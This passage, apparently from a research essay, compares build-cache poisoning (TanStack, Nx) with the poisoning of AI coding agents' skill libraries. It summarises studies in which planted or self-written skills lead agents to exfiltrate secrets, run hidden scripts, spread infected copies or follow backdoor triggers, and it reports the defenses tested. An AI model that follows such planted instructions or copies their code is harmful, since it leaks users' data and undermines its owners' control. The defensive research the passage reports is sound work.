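A simple alert for packages published by failed runs might have worked even at Level 2. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared on npm while they were running. SLSA points out that the standard tools for checking attestations ignore whether a run succeeded, and that such an alert would have caught the attack within minutes. The alert would not have caught an attacker who left the tests intact.

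### Building with and without the cache

Someone who favors fresh machines can reasonably answer that a job that restores a cache has not really started fresh. TanStack's release runs fail SLSA's rule that a build's output must be identical with or without the cache. If the runs had downloaded their packages afresh, they would not have published the malicious versions.

The test is harder to use as a routine check because, taken literally, it means building everything twice, which takes more time than the cache saves. An outside party can do the second build instead. SLSA describes rebuilders, independent groups that build a project's source on their own machines and publish the results. A poisoned cache in the original project doesn't affect their builds. If the same source always produces exactly the same file, a difference between the two versions also exposes the tampering.

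SLSA gives two examples of how the output can go wrong, and they need different remedies. In the first, the cache key covers only a source file that checks users' logins and omits the compiler settings. An attacker compiles the file with a setting that makes every login succeed. The next build computes the same key and restores the attacker's version. The remedy is a key that covers everything that went into the result, including the settings and the compiler itself.

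Keys with gaps like this are easy to find. Nx, which makes a popular build tool of the same name, tested several widely used open-source projects. In many cases, it could edit a file that the build compiled into its output without changing the cache key. This can cause trouble even without an attacker, since a colleague's half-finished work on one branch can end up in another branch's build.

In SLSA's second example, the cache key covers everything it should. The attacker watches a legitimate build, notes the key, and saves a harmful file under it. A more detailed key would not help, because the attacker could copy that too. SLSA therefore requires that either only the trusted part of the build service can save entries, or each entry has its own Level 3 record showing which build produced it. GitHub's cache had neither protection when Khan and the TanStack attacker used it.

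With a flaw that Nx disclosed in 2025, an attacker doesn't even have to write to the cache directly. The flaw affects projects that use Nx or a similar tool with a shared cache in their own cloud storage. The cache stores finished results, such as a whole compiled application, under a hash of the source files. If the hash matches, the tool uses the stored result instead of building again. Nx rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

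Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* explains the attack as a race. A contributor creates a branch whose source files are identical to main's, but changes the CI instructions so that the build tool inserts harmful code into its output. Because the source is the same, the tool computes the same hash as it would on main. Builds from both branches therefore share one cache entry, and the first to finish fills it. The contributor can skip the tests and other checks to finish sooner. When main's pipeline checks the cache, it finds a result with a matching hash, skips the build and deploys the contributor's version to production. The contributor then deletes the branch.

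In this attack, the cache key correctly identifies the source files, and the tool computes it in the normal way. The stored result is still false, because the hash covers only the build's inputs and doesn't constrain what the build tool does with them. Encrypting the stored files doesn't help, since the tool encrypts a file that is already harmful. Limiting access to the storage doesn't help either if pull request jobs can write to it.

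The Nx case also involves a poisoned artifact, but here the cached file is the finished product, and the trusted job passes it on without building anything. At TanStack, the cache held packages that the release job used while doing its own build. TanStack's users received the malicious packages, whereas Nx describes how an attack would proceed and does not name a victim, so the evidence for the Nx route is a recognized design flaw. Such an attack would also leave investigators with poor records, because the CI system records that a valid artifact arrived in the cache but not which branch it came from.

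## The case that a skill library is the same channel as a build cache

TanStack's release job started on a new machine and still published malicious packages, because it restored a folder that an earlier job had saved. An agent that works in a new sandbox for every task can fail the same way if it loads its skills from a store that outlasts the sandbox. Seven points of comparison support the claim that a skill library and a build cache are the same channel.

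| | Build cache | Skill library |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | A CI job that saves a folder | A user who installs a skill, or an agent that writes one |
| Store | The CI provider's storage, apart from the runner | A folder, a repository or the provider's storage, apart from the sandbox |
| Lookup | The exact key, then a key that begins the same way | A description that seems to fit the task |
| Reader | Later jobs on the same branch, or on any branch if main saved the entry | Later tasks in one project, in all of a user's projects, or across an organization |
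| Authority gained | The later job's secrets and publishing rights | The files, accounts and programs open to the later task |
| Lifetime | Until a week passes without use, or the storage fills up | Usually until someone deletes the skill |
| Log of writes | The time and key of each entry, but no signature on its contents | A full history in a repository, often nothing in a personal folder |

### How skills get into the library

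Skills arrive by more routes than cache entries do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills*, teams can share them through version control, and a user can copy one into a personal folder.

An agent's own tasks can add skills too. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to save successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. In Claude Code, the agent can record how to check a project's code so that, as Anthropic puts it, "later runs and other agents follow the same steps". The recorded skill can replace the built-in checking skill. If a skill with the built-in skill's name is in place when a session starts, Claude Code tells the agent to run it before committing any change other than to documentation or tests. So later tasks can routinely run a skill that an earlier task wrote.

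Many skills come from strangers. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, cite a public marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review. Installing a harmful skill from there is more like installing a malicious npm package than restoring a poisoned cache, because no earlier run had to leave anything behind. The cache comparison fits best when one task writes or changes a skill that another task uses. But later tasks can load a harmful skill from the library however it got there.

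A skill library, like a build cache, is stored separately from the machine that does the work. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, developers can load skills from a GitHub repository attached to the session. A new container starts with whatever skills the repository holds at that moment.

### An entry nobody asked for by name

When GitHub finds no exact match for a CI job's cache key, it can restore an entry whose key begins the same way. It also provides an output showing whether the match was exact, so a workflow could check that output and discard an inexact match.

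An agent usually loads whichever skills have descriptions that seem to fit the task, rather than making an exact request. Qu and colleagues point out that the text of these skills then enters the model's context without an integrity check.

Such loose matching gives a skill's author a lot of influence over when agents use it. The TanStack attacker had to save an entry under the key that the release workflow would look for, but the author of a harmful skill only needs a description that fits the kind of task they want to reach. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) found that controlling one sentence of the description raised an attack's average success rate by more than ten percentage points. The agent reads the description at the start of a session, before it sees the user's task.

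Loose matching also makes the attack less dependable. A job restores a poisoned entry whenever the key matches, but an agent may pass over a harmful skill for a benign one that fits the task better. In a library of hundreds of skills, agents might seldom load the harmful one. But some products use exact names for part of the lookup. In OpenClaw, workspace skills take precedence over others of the same name, so a harmful workspace skill could displace a familiar one without a persuasive description.

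### What a later task adds

GitHub limits a cache entry to certain branches, and Claude Code limits a skill according to where its files are stored. According to Anthropic, a skill in a project's folder applies only to that project, one in the user's personal folder applies to all of that user's projects, and an enterprise skill applies to everyone in the organization. Anthropic also says that developers who upload their own skills through its API share them with a whole workspace, a division of the customer's account. A personal or enterprise skill therefore resembles an entry in the main branch's cache, because many later runs can load it.

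The attacker can do whatever the later task can do. A poisoned build tool could use TanStack's publishing token only because the release job had access to it. Similarly, a harmful skill can do much more damage in a task that can send email and make payments than in one that can only access a single spreadsheet.

Unlike a computer running a poisoned build tool, a model may notice that an instruction has nothing to do with the task and refuse to follow it. How well the comparison between a skill library and a build cache holds in practice depends on how often models refuse.

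Skills often last longer than build cache entries and have poorer records. Unlike an unused cache entry, a skill in a personal folder doesn't expire. GitHub's records let TanStack find the minute the poisoned entry was saved. A skill in a repository has at least as good a history, but a folder copied by hand may have none. Anthropic's advice to use skills only from trusted sources helps when someone installs a skill, but not if a later task alters the file.

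SLSA's test of building with and without the cache also has no equivalent for a skill, because a good skill is supposed to change what the agent does.

### Experiments with a harmful skill already installed

Three groups of researchers gave agents harmful skills and counted how often the agents acted on them. All three assumed that the first step, getting the skill into the library, had already succeeded.

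Schmotz and colleagues inserted harmful instructions into 23 otherwise legitimate skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, making 202 pairs. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Plainly destructive instructions, such as deleting the user's files, succeeded in anywhere from 8.5% of single attempts with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

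Other instructions were harmful only in context. For instance, copying every edited document to an outside server could be a sensible backup or theft, depending on the company. With no policy on the matter, agents followed 8.6% to 67.6% of these instructions, depending on the model. (The paper's running text gives higher figures, from 41% to 79%.) When the researchers added a company policy that forbade the action, the range fell to 2.9% to 56.8%.

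Schmotz and colleagues also asked models to screen skills before use. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and only 4.4% of the tampered ones, but it rejected every skill whose unusual action the company's policy had expressly approved. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was more willing to accept approved actions, but it recommended 35.3% of the tampered skills when there was no such policy.

Qu and colleagues used a less direct method, placing harmful code inside the examples in a skill's documentation, where an agent might copy it into its own work and run it. They had a model generate variations on 81 samples written by experts until they had 1,070 poisoned skills. They tested each skill on one routine request in eight combinations of agent and model.

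Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the harmful code in 2.3% of trials, the lowest rate, and the open-source agent OpenHands with GLM-4.7 ran it in 27.1%, the highest. Inside Claude Code, GLM-4.7 ran it in only 2.4% of trials, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Two combinations of agent and model had technical errors in more than 60% of trials, so their true rates may be higher than reported. When the researchers replaced the disguised code with an undisguised instruction, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 never carried it out.

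A scanner that examined the files without running them caught 90.7% of the poisoned skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model's safety training. Scanners did much worse against a different attack in *SkillJect* (2026), where four tools had accuracies between 53.1% and 65.0%. A high detection rate on one collection of harmful skills is therefore weak evidence of how well a scanner will do on another.

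Both experiments measured what happens in a single task. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark that covers later stages of a skill's use and reports success rates of up to 86.3%, criticizes earlier studies in general for this. A cache attack depends on reuse, so the most relevant experiment is one that uses the same harmful skill repeatedly.

Hao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill, Two Masters*, did this with newer models. They attached a harmful action to a helper program that was useful for the kind of task the skill covered, then froze the package and tested it on tasks they had not used to build it. The 90 tasks came from two benchmarks, and the five kinds of harm affected only dummy data. Each package had two attempts at each task.

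The four combinations were DeepSeek Pro in an agent built with the Deep Agents framework, Claude Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Luna in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity. On the 46 tasks from the first benchmark, the harm occurred in at least one of the two attempts in 69% to 88% of cases. On the 44 tasks from the second, the range was 71% to 96% with every skill weighted equally. The agents often completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

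Eight of the skills applied to several tasks each, for a total of 35 tasks. On average, an unchanged package did harm in 83% to 97% of the tasks for its skill. With DeepSeek Pro, 82.5% of the packages did harm in all their tasks, and even with Gemini, half did.

Every attempt began with a new session and a new sandbox, but this made no difference to the attack because each sandbox received the skill. The result closely resembles what happened at TanStack, except that the researchers supplied the skill themselves instead of having an earlier task write it. It is strong evidence that later runs will read a harmful entry and act on it, but not that an untrusted run can create one.

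The main defense in this experiment was the agent's own caution. In a separate test on 25 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Hao and colleagues compared their method with a cruder one modeled on *Skill-Inject*. With the cruder skills, Sonnet read the added code in about half of the trials and often voiced suspicion, and the harm occurred in 45% of cases. With the useful helper, it read the code in only 5.6% of trials, and the harm occurred in 72%. In some trials with other models, the agent read the helper's main file but missed the harmful code, which was in a second file it didn't read.

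### A note left in the workspace

A harmful task can also leave ordinary files in a persistent workspace for a later skill to trust. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of skills that naturally run one after the other. For example, one might write a report and the next turn it into a PDF.

The researchers changed both skills. The first did its normal work and also left a plausible note in the workspace. The second contained the harmful script, with instructions to read the note and treat it as the reason for running the script. They built the attack from 62 pairs of published skills and seven harmful scripts, and excluded cases where changing the second skill alone was enough. After up to twelve rounds of revision, the attack succeeded in 76% of the remaining cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

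They then compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent did both parts of the work in one session. In the second, it did them in separate sessions that shared a workspace. In the third, the control, only the second session took place. The table gives the share of attempts in which the script ran.

| Model | One session | Two sessions | Second session only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 95.3% | 14.1% |
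| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.9% | 60.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 63.1% | 6.0% |

Dividing the work between sessions made the attack more successful. Wu and colleagues think this is because an agent that has just written the note can see the whole plan, while an agent in a new session treats the note as established fact. When they gave the second session a summary of the first, the success rates hardly changed. So a new session doesn't necessarily make an agent more careful about old files, and may make it less careful.

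The control confirms that the note from the first session mattered, but probably not because it overcame refusals. Without the note, the agent usually neither ran nor refused the script, which makes sense because the instructions tied the script to the note. In the few cases where it did one or the other, it ran the script more than 80% of the time. The sample seems to consist of attacks that had already worked once, so an attacker who chose a pair of skills at random should expect to succeed less often.

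A reviewer who checks each skill separately can easily miss this attack. The first skill only writes a note, as many legitimate skills do. The second includes an instruction to run a script under a condition that looks like part of the workflow, and the reviewer can't see that another skill is there to make the condition true. The full script is still present, so a scanner that recognized it could raise an alarm. But a reviewer who checks only whether each step has a sensible reason will find a reason for every step.

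Warning the agent helped only a little. The researchers told two more models, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, to inspect every script and check that it was relevant before running it. The attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time with GPT-5.5. The largest improvement was with MiniMax-M3, where the success rate for one set of attacks fell from 95% to 83%.

A workspace can carry an attack into later sessions even without a second skill. Qu and colleagues found that Codex, while following a poisoned skill, could create settings files that changed where the computer's package installer looked for software. The sandbox allowed this because the files were in a folder the agent could write to. The files stayed after the session and would have remained even if the skill were deleted, so any later installation could fetch the attacker's packages.

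### Fifty tasks with one tainted skill

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a library contains one harmful skill, and the agent retrieves it in 3% of tasks. The chance that a given task leaves it alone is 0.97. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of the next 50 leave it alone is 0.97 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.22. The chance of at least one use is therefore

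1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

The chance of at least one use passes 50% at the 23rd task. It is only about 26% by the tenth, so an owner who checked the first ten tasks would probably see nothing wrong.

If the owner wipes the library after each task, a harmful skill that arrives during Monday's task has no chance of affecting any of the next 50. The attacker has to get in again each time. This holds only if the wipe restores a clean starting copy. If the harmful skill is in the starting copy, every task receives it again and the chance is still 78%.

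An agent can retrieve a skill without being harmed by it. If 27.1% of uses lead to harm, the highest rate that Qu and colleagues measured for harmful code running, the chance of harm is about 0.8% per task and 33% over 50 tasks. At their lowest rate, 2.3%, it is about 3% over 50 tasks.

Real tasks aren't independent draws, so an agent that does the same work every day will retrieve a matching skill far more often than one that seldom does that work. The experiments by Hao and colleagues also suggest that a package that works on one task tends to work on others. The risk is therefore probably concentrated in a few skills and a few kinds of task.

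### One user, several levels of trust

Many skill libraries belong to one person, who installs the skills, sets the tasks and owns the accounts. One could reasonably object that such a library has no untrusted run. A CI cache is dangerous because strangers can start jobs in the same repository, but they can't normally give tasks to someone's private agent.

The objection is correct if everything that reaches the agent comes from the owner or from a source the owner trusts equally. For example, an agent that works only on the owner's ledgers, with skills the owner wrote, can keep its library for years without giving an outsider a way in. It might save a bad skill by mistake and repeat the mistake for months, but that is a quality problem, since no attacker can choose what the skill does. The channel is also harmless to the owner if no later task has any authority worth stealing.

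But having one user doesn't guarantee one level of trust. If the same agent starts reading emailed invoices, web pages or unfamiliar code repositories, it is in the same position as the agent that opened the stranger's calendar file. The channel reopens if a task that handles outside material can write to the library that the bookkeeping task reads, and the agent doesn't check where a saved skill came from. This is true even though the owner still sets every task, just as TanStack's maintainers wrote every workflow.

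Shared libraries weaken the objection further. When a developer loads skills from a repository, anyone who can get a change accepted there can alter the library. When a company shares skills with all its staff, a skill that one employee installs carelessly can reach a colleague with payroll access. In a single-user library with outside material, the risk depends largely on how easily that material can lead an agent to write a harmful skill itself.

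## The case that agents can poison their own libraries

When TanStack's release job restored a poisoned folder, it only ran the harmful code. An agent with a skill library can also use the skills it retrieves as models for new ones, so it can copy the style of a harmful skill into other tools.

Researchers who stress this difference accept that a skill library works like a build cache, but they add that the agent reading the library also writes to it. Harmful material can therefore enter without an outsider having write access, and it can remain after someone deletes what the outsider supplied. Experiments that install a finished harmful skill can't test this claim, because they skip the step in which the agent writes. Four studies published between August and November 2026 include that step.

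### A harmful skill as a template

Wu and colleagues, in *EVOMAL*, assume an attacker who can publish a few skills in a library that the agent uses. The attacker can't see the model, its instructions or its tasks, and needs the agent only to read one of the published skills, not to run it.

Each planted skill was a working programming tool, such as one that runs a project's tests. The researchers surrounded the tool with code that appeared to do required reporting, and they added comments with instructions to copy that code. The code collected secrets from the machine and sent them to a server. In the experiments, the secrets were fake and the server was local.

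The test agent combined mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source coding agent, with Voyager's skill memory. Its library held 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. For each task, the agent received the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task, as text to read, and wrote a new tool. The researchers used 153 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, chosen because their descriptions mention programming tools.

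Wu and colleagues define the agent self-poisoning rate as the share of tasks on which the agent writes and stores a new skill that reproduces the planted pattern. The rate is the product of how often the agent retrieves a planted skill and how often it then copies the pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a planted skill among the five skills it retrieved in 78.4% of tasks and copied the pattern in 53.3% of those, so its self-poisoning rate was 0.784 × 0.533 ≈ 41.8%.

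That was the highest rate among six models. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest, at 20.3%. Counting the eight originals, the agents ended up with between 39 and 72 harmful skills. Nearly every copy also ran and contacted the server.

The comments included instructions to copy the code, so part of the effect is instruction-following. But when the researchers removed the comments and the rest of the disguise, DeepSeek still reproduced the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks. In a control run with nothing harmful in the library, it copied harmless helper code on 13.7% of tasks, so 11.1% looks like its ordinary rate of copying. More forceful commands did not help the attacker, and on one group of tasks they lowered the rate from 50.0% to 40.6%.

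An attacker who knows what kind of work the agent does can raise the rate by changing only the names and descriptions of the planted skills to suit that work. This raised the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 86.7% on problems about a testing tool, although there were only 15 of them. Across 85 problems covering three kinds of task, the six models had rates between 35.3% and 63.5%.

The setup favors the attack, because the agent had to write a tool on every task and could not run one it had retrieved. An agent that mostly reuses its skills would make fewer copies. The choice of tasks also matters, since DeepSeek's rate over all 500 problems in the benchmark was 25.8%. But OpenHands and Claude Code, running the same DeepSeek model, had rates similar to the test agent's, so the effect is not limited to a research prototype.

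### Deleting the original

In the earlier example of fifty tasks with one tainted skill, the library still held one tainted skill at the end, however often the agent had used it. Copying changes that. Suppose the agent retrieves each tainted skill with probability p per task, and copies it into a new skill with probability q when it does. Each tainted skill then adds pq new ones per task on average. A library with N tainted skills before a task has an average of N + Npq = N(1 + pq) after it. Starting from one, the expected number after t tasks is

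(1 + pq)^t

With the invented values p = 0.03 and q = 0.3, pq is 0.009, and 1.009^200 ≈ 6.0. After 200 tasks the library holds about six tainted skills on average.

If the owner now finds the original and deletes it, an average of five copies remain under names the agent chose, and the agent can go on copying them. Deleting the original cleans the library only if the agent has never copied it, and the chance of that after 200 tasks is 0.991^200, or about 16%. After ten tasks it is 91%. TanStack could delete its poisoned cache entries ten hours after the attacker saved them and know that the cache was clean, but the owner of a library that an agent writes to has to act much sooner.

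The formula exaggerates long-run growth because it ignores competition between copies. An agent retrieves only a few skills per task, so as copies accumulate, they compete to be retrieved. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with their own growth model, which also multiplies retrieval by copying. They removed the planted skills after one round of tasks and ran five more rounds. Between rounds, they replaced half the library with skills the agent had just written. In the table, a growth figure above 1 means that the infection spreads without the attacker's originals.

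| Model | Self-poisoning rate in the main test | Predicted growth per round | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 5.51 | 0.46 |

The predictions were too high for every model, by factors of 1.5 to 12. DeepSeek's infection almost vanished, although the predictions had put it among the worst cases. DeepSeek copied more readily than any other model, but its tools were so specific to one task that it never retrieved its harmful copies again. Qwen wrote general-purpose helpers that kept fitting new tasks, and its self-poisoning rate roughly doubled, to 68%, with none of the attacker's own skills left in the library.

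Deleting the originals was therefore enough for two of the six models. With GPT-OSS the infection had halved by the end, and with the other three it persisted or grew. This is awkward for anyone building such agents, because a skill library is meant to collect tools that are useful for many tasks, and writing such tools kept the infection going.

Clearing out old skills doesn't necessarily help either. In a separate test with DeepSeek, the infection shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library each round, but when they replaced three quarters, it was still growing after five rounds. The agent's new skills, many of them infected, were replacing harmless old ones.

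### Finding the copies

An owner who searches for the planted skills by name will not find the versions the agent wrote. Wu and colleagues tested a blocklist of every planted name, and it caught none of 275 infected skills that agents had written. A code scanner caught 85%, but it also flagged 19% of the agents' clean skills, and changing one line of the harmful code cut its catch rate to 7%.

The researchers also prove that a defense can't reduce copying once the agent has read a planted skill if it examines only the attacker's submissions and the names of the tools the agent calls. The agent's copy is a new file with a new name, so the defense never examines it. A record of authorship has a similar weakness, since it would correctly name the owner's agent as the copy's author.

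Checking new skills when the agent saves them can be too late. One filter kept every infected skill out of the library, but the agent had already run its new tool by then, and on 49 of 153 tasks the harmful code had contacted the server.

The most effective low-overhead defense was a four-line note in the agent's standing instructions. It warns that retrieved code may contain parts falsely presented as mandatory, and tells the agent to write only what the task needs. With the note, self-poisoning fell to 1.8% or less in the main tests. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents completed about as many tasks with the note as without it.

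The note works because it describes this specific trick. General advice to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%. Wu and colleagues rewrote the planted skills in several ways to get around the note, and the rate stayed at or below 1.3%. They did not test an attacker who has the note's exact text and keeps adjusting the skill to get around it.

Their stricter proposal divides the library in two. Skills the agent writes go into a quarantine that it can't retrieve from, and a curator signs the ones that may leave. An infected copy can then spread only if the curator approves it, whichever model the agent uses. A planted skill already in the approved part can still cause harm in the tasks that retrieve it. The agent also can't use its own new skills until the curator approves them.

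### Getting in through tasks

The attacker in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) only writes some of the agent's tasks and, unlike the attacker in *EVOMAL*, doesn't have to publish anything in the library. That makes the experiment the closest match to the story of Monday's stranger and Tuesday's accounts.

Every task starts in a new container with a new conversation, and only the skill library carries over. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to a team server, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup in another project, a request that would be safe without the saved skill. The agent follows the skill and sets up that project to send its private settings to the same outside server.

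The benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence has nine malicious tasks and nine related but harmless ones, and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running MiniMax-M2.7, with various methods of turning experience into skills. All 21 combinations of agent and method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the new session.

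This is direct evidence against relying on a fresh environment for every run. It also fills a gap in the experiments by Hao and colleagues, who wrote the harmful skills themselves. The main reservation is that the agents met far more malicious tasks than a real agent usually would. Half of the tasks they learned from were malicious, and the researchers built the sequences around patterns that an automated search had already found to work. The rates are therefore weak evidence of everyday risk.

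Mao and colleagues also tested a defense, SafeEvolve, on OpenClaw. When the agent writes a skill, a separate model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. When a later task calls for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and retires any skill that repeatedly appears in harmful runs. In the new session, the share of tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the share that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

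The repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so the agent completed less of its legitimate work in the new session. A more conservative version keeps a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. It cut harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept the agent's completion of legitimate work within 1.3 points of the undefended agent's.

### A rule that waits for a trigger

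Mao and colleagues' attacker openly asks for harmful things, but the attacker in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) submits tasks to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that has no effect until a particular trigger appears. The attacker writes the instructions and reference answers for a limited number of training tasks, and can later add the trigger to a task. The attacker has no access to the victim's model, its skills or the records it learns from. This is roughly the position of a stranger who can open pull requests but can't edit the repository.

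The attacker practices on a copy of the victim's learning system, which is realistic because several such systems are open source. A harmful rule works only if the victim's system writes it into a skill, the agent loads that skill when the trigger appears, the agent follows the rule, and following it has the intended effect. Lin and colleagues' method, BadEvolve, checks which of these steps failed in each attempt and changes the tasks accordingly.

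They tested four skill-learning systems (Trace2Skill, SkillGrad, SkillOpt and A-Evolve) on benchmarks of spreadsheet work, questions about Wikipedia tables and questions about US Treasury documents. The main model was Kimi-K2.5. In most tests, the planted rule was to add something harmless to the agent's work, such as a line repeating a code from the trigger. An attacker could use the same method to add a malicious link.

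The agent followed the rule on 79.6% of triggered tasks on average, ranging from 59.3% to 100% across the twelve combinations of system and benchmark. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The attacker did not need to know the victim's model. When the attacker rehearsed with three other models, the average was 84.6% over the combinations tested.

Making the agent give wrong answers was harder. On the Wikipedia questions with A-Evolve, the trigger spoiled 80.0% of Kimi's otherwise correct answers and 54.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With Trace2Skill, it spoiled 34.0% of Kimi's. In one case, the agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, then followed its skill's final step and answered 25. The poisoned tasks had presented adding one as a normal part of the solution whenever the table's caption contained a certain kind of reference number.

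Here too, the attacker supplied a large share of the training material, usually 20 poisoned tasks alongside 40 or 50 clean ones. Attack success generally rose with the number of poisoned tasks. Such a large share is plausible for a new system that collects tasks from the public, but much less so for an agent with one owner and a long history of work. Lin and colleagues leave defenses to future work.

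### Habits learned from successful tasks

As a precaution, a designer might let an agent learn only from tasks it completed correctly. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that tries to defeat this precaution using only successful records. The attacker chooses which of these records the agent learns from, up to 15 in the main tests, and may attach explanatory notes, but can't change what the agent did, the result, or the finished skill.

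The method relies on habits that are right in some situations and wrong in others. For example, the PAWS benchmark tests whether an agent can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. In one record, the sentences differed only in punctuation and the order of a date, so an agent that compared their words would correctly answer yes. Comparing words fails badly as a general rule, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. The attacker collects cases where the habit worked, and the learning system uses them to write a skill that omits the conditions under which the habit works.

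The researchers tested two learning systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, on PAWS, on HANS (a benchmark of logical inference between sentences), and on data-handling problems from the programming benchmark DS-1000. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent was right with clean skills and wrong with the poisoned one in a way that showed the habit. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attack success rates ranged from 17.9% to 95.7%.

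Both extremes came from PAWS. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8% with Trace2Skill, which gives the agent the skill on every task. It fell from 80.0% to 57.6% with AutoSkill, which retrieves skills when they seem relevant. The damage therefore depends heavily on how the agent reads its library. With GPT-5.5, success rates were between 17.2% and 52.3%.

The claim that the harm comes from genuine successes needs some qualification, because much of the harm depends on the attacker's notes, which explain how the habit supposedly produced the correct result in each record. When the researchers removed the notes on HANS with AutoSkill, accuracy returned from 24% to 96%, so the successful records alone did no visible damage there. An attacker who can select and annotate an agent's training records also has more access than one who can only send it tasks. The attacks in these tests caused wrong answers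 rather than data theft.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two earlier attacks that put harmful behavior openly into the records. The learning systems' own analysis rejected 24 of 36 attempts, and only three produced the complete harmful skill, so ordinary quality control offers some protection against crude poisoning. The researchers recommend that skills preserve the conditions under which a habit applies, but they don't test a defense based on this.

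### Unsafe tools without an attacker

An agent can also fill its library with unsafe tools even when nobody is attacking it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's attempts to improve itself cause unintended harm. In their tests, agents that made their own tools created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are now well out of date. The same agents failed to recognize and reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time, although that result involves an attacker.

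A tool that is safe for the task it was written for can be unsafe when an agent reuses it for another. Suppose the maintainer's agent writes a tool that puts sample calendar files on a public web page so that users can download them. Months later, the agent needs to share the draft accounts with a colleague and reuses the tool. This makes the accounts public, even though nobody planted anything malicious in the library.

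Saved experience can also weaken a model's caution. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from ordinary programming problems for three rounds. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

Later work has studied the problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests misevolution in memory and tools, and measures how often an agent's reuse of a stored tool is unsafe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents practice on harmless household tasks and then face harmful instructions. Wu and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that self-improvement can erode safety without an attacker. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how tool libraries can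 gradually become riskier by adopting disguised malicious tools, dropping safety tools under selection pressure, and combining tools that are safe separately but dangerous together.

An unsafe tool written without an attacker's influence is closer to a bug than to a poisoned cache entry, but that distinction may disappear once someone exploits the tool. If an agent writes a file reader with a security hole, an attacker can later break in by sending a malicious file, without having influenced any earlier run.

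### No "same output without it" test

SLSA's test compares a build's output with and without its cache. Any difference is a fault, so the person checking doesn't need to know what the attack does or how it got in.

An owner keeps a skill because it changes the agent's work, so somebody has to decide whether a given change is the improvement the owner wanted. This is the deepest difference between a CI cache and a skill library, and it remains even if the agent never copies a harmful skill.

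One substitute is to keep a skill only if it improves the agent's results. SkillOpt does something close to this, accepting an update only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks doesn't fall. In one case that Lin and colleagues followed closely, this check kept the planted rule out in only one of five runs. A backdoor that stays inactive until triggered doesn't lower scores on ordinary tasks, so a performance test is unlikely to reject it.

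The results from Mao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Learning from experience improved the agents' useful work in 15 of 21 combinations, but it also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An owner who chose a learning method by useful work alone would miss the increase in harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states the general principle that showing an agent can reuse a skill does not show that the reuse is safe.

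Comparing runs with and without a skill is still useful. Because Mao and colleagues had defined harm in advance, they could first confirm that an agent with no saved skills did none on their harmless tasks, and then attribute later harm to the library. An owner could similarly allow a skill for reading bank statements to change the agent's answers but not the servers it contacts. That rule would expose Monday's skill, which sends the statements to a stranger, but not a skill that turns 24 into 25 or one that contacts the stranger's server only when a trigger is present. Language models also vary from run to run, so some differences will appear even if the skill has no effect.

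### Thompson's compiler

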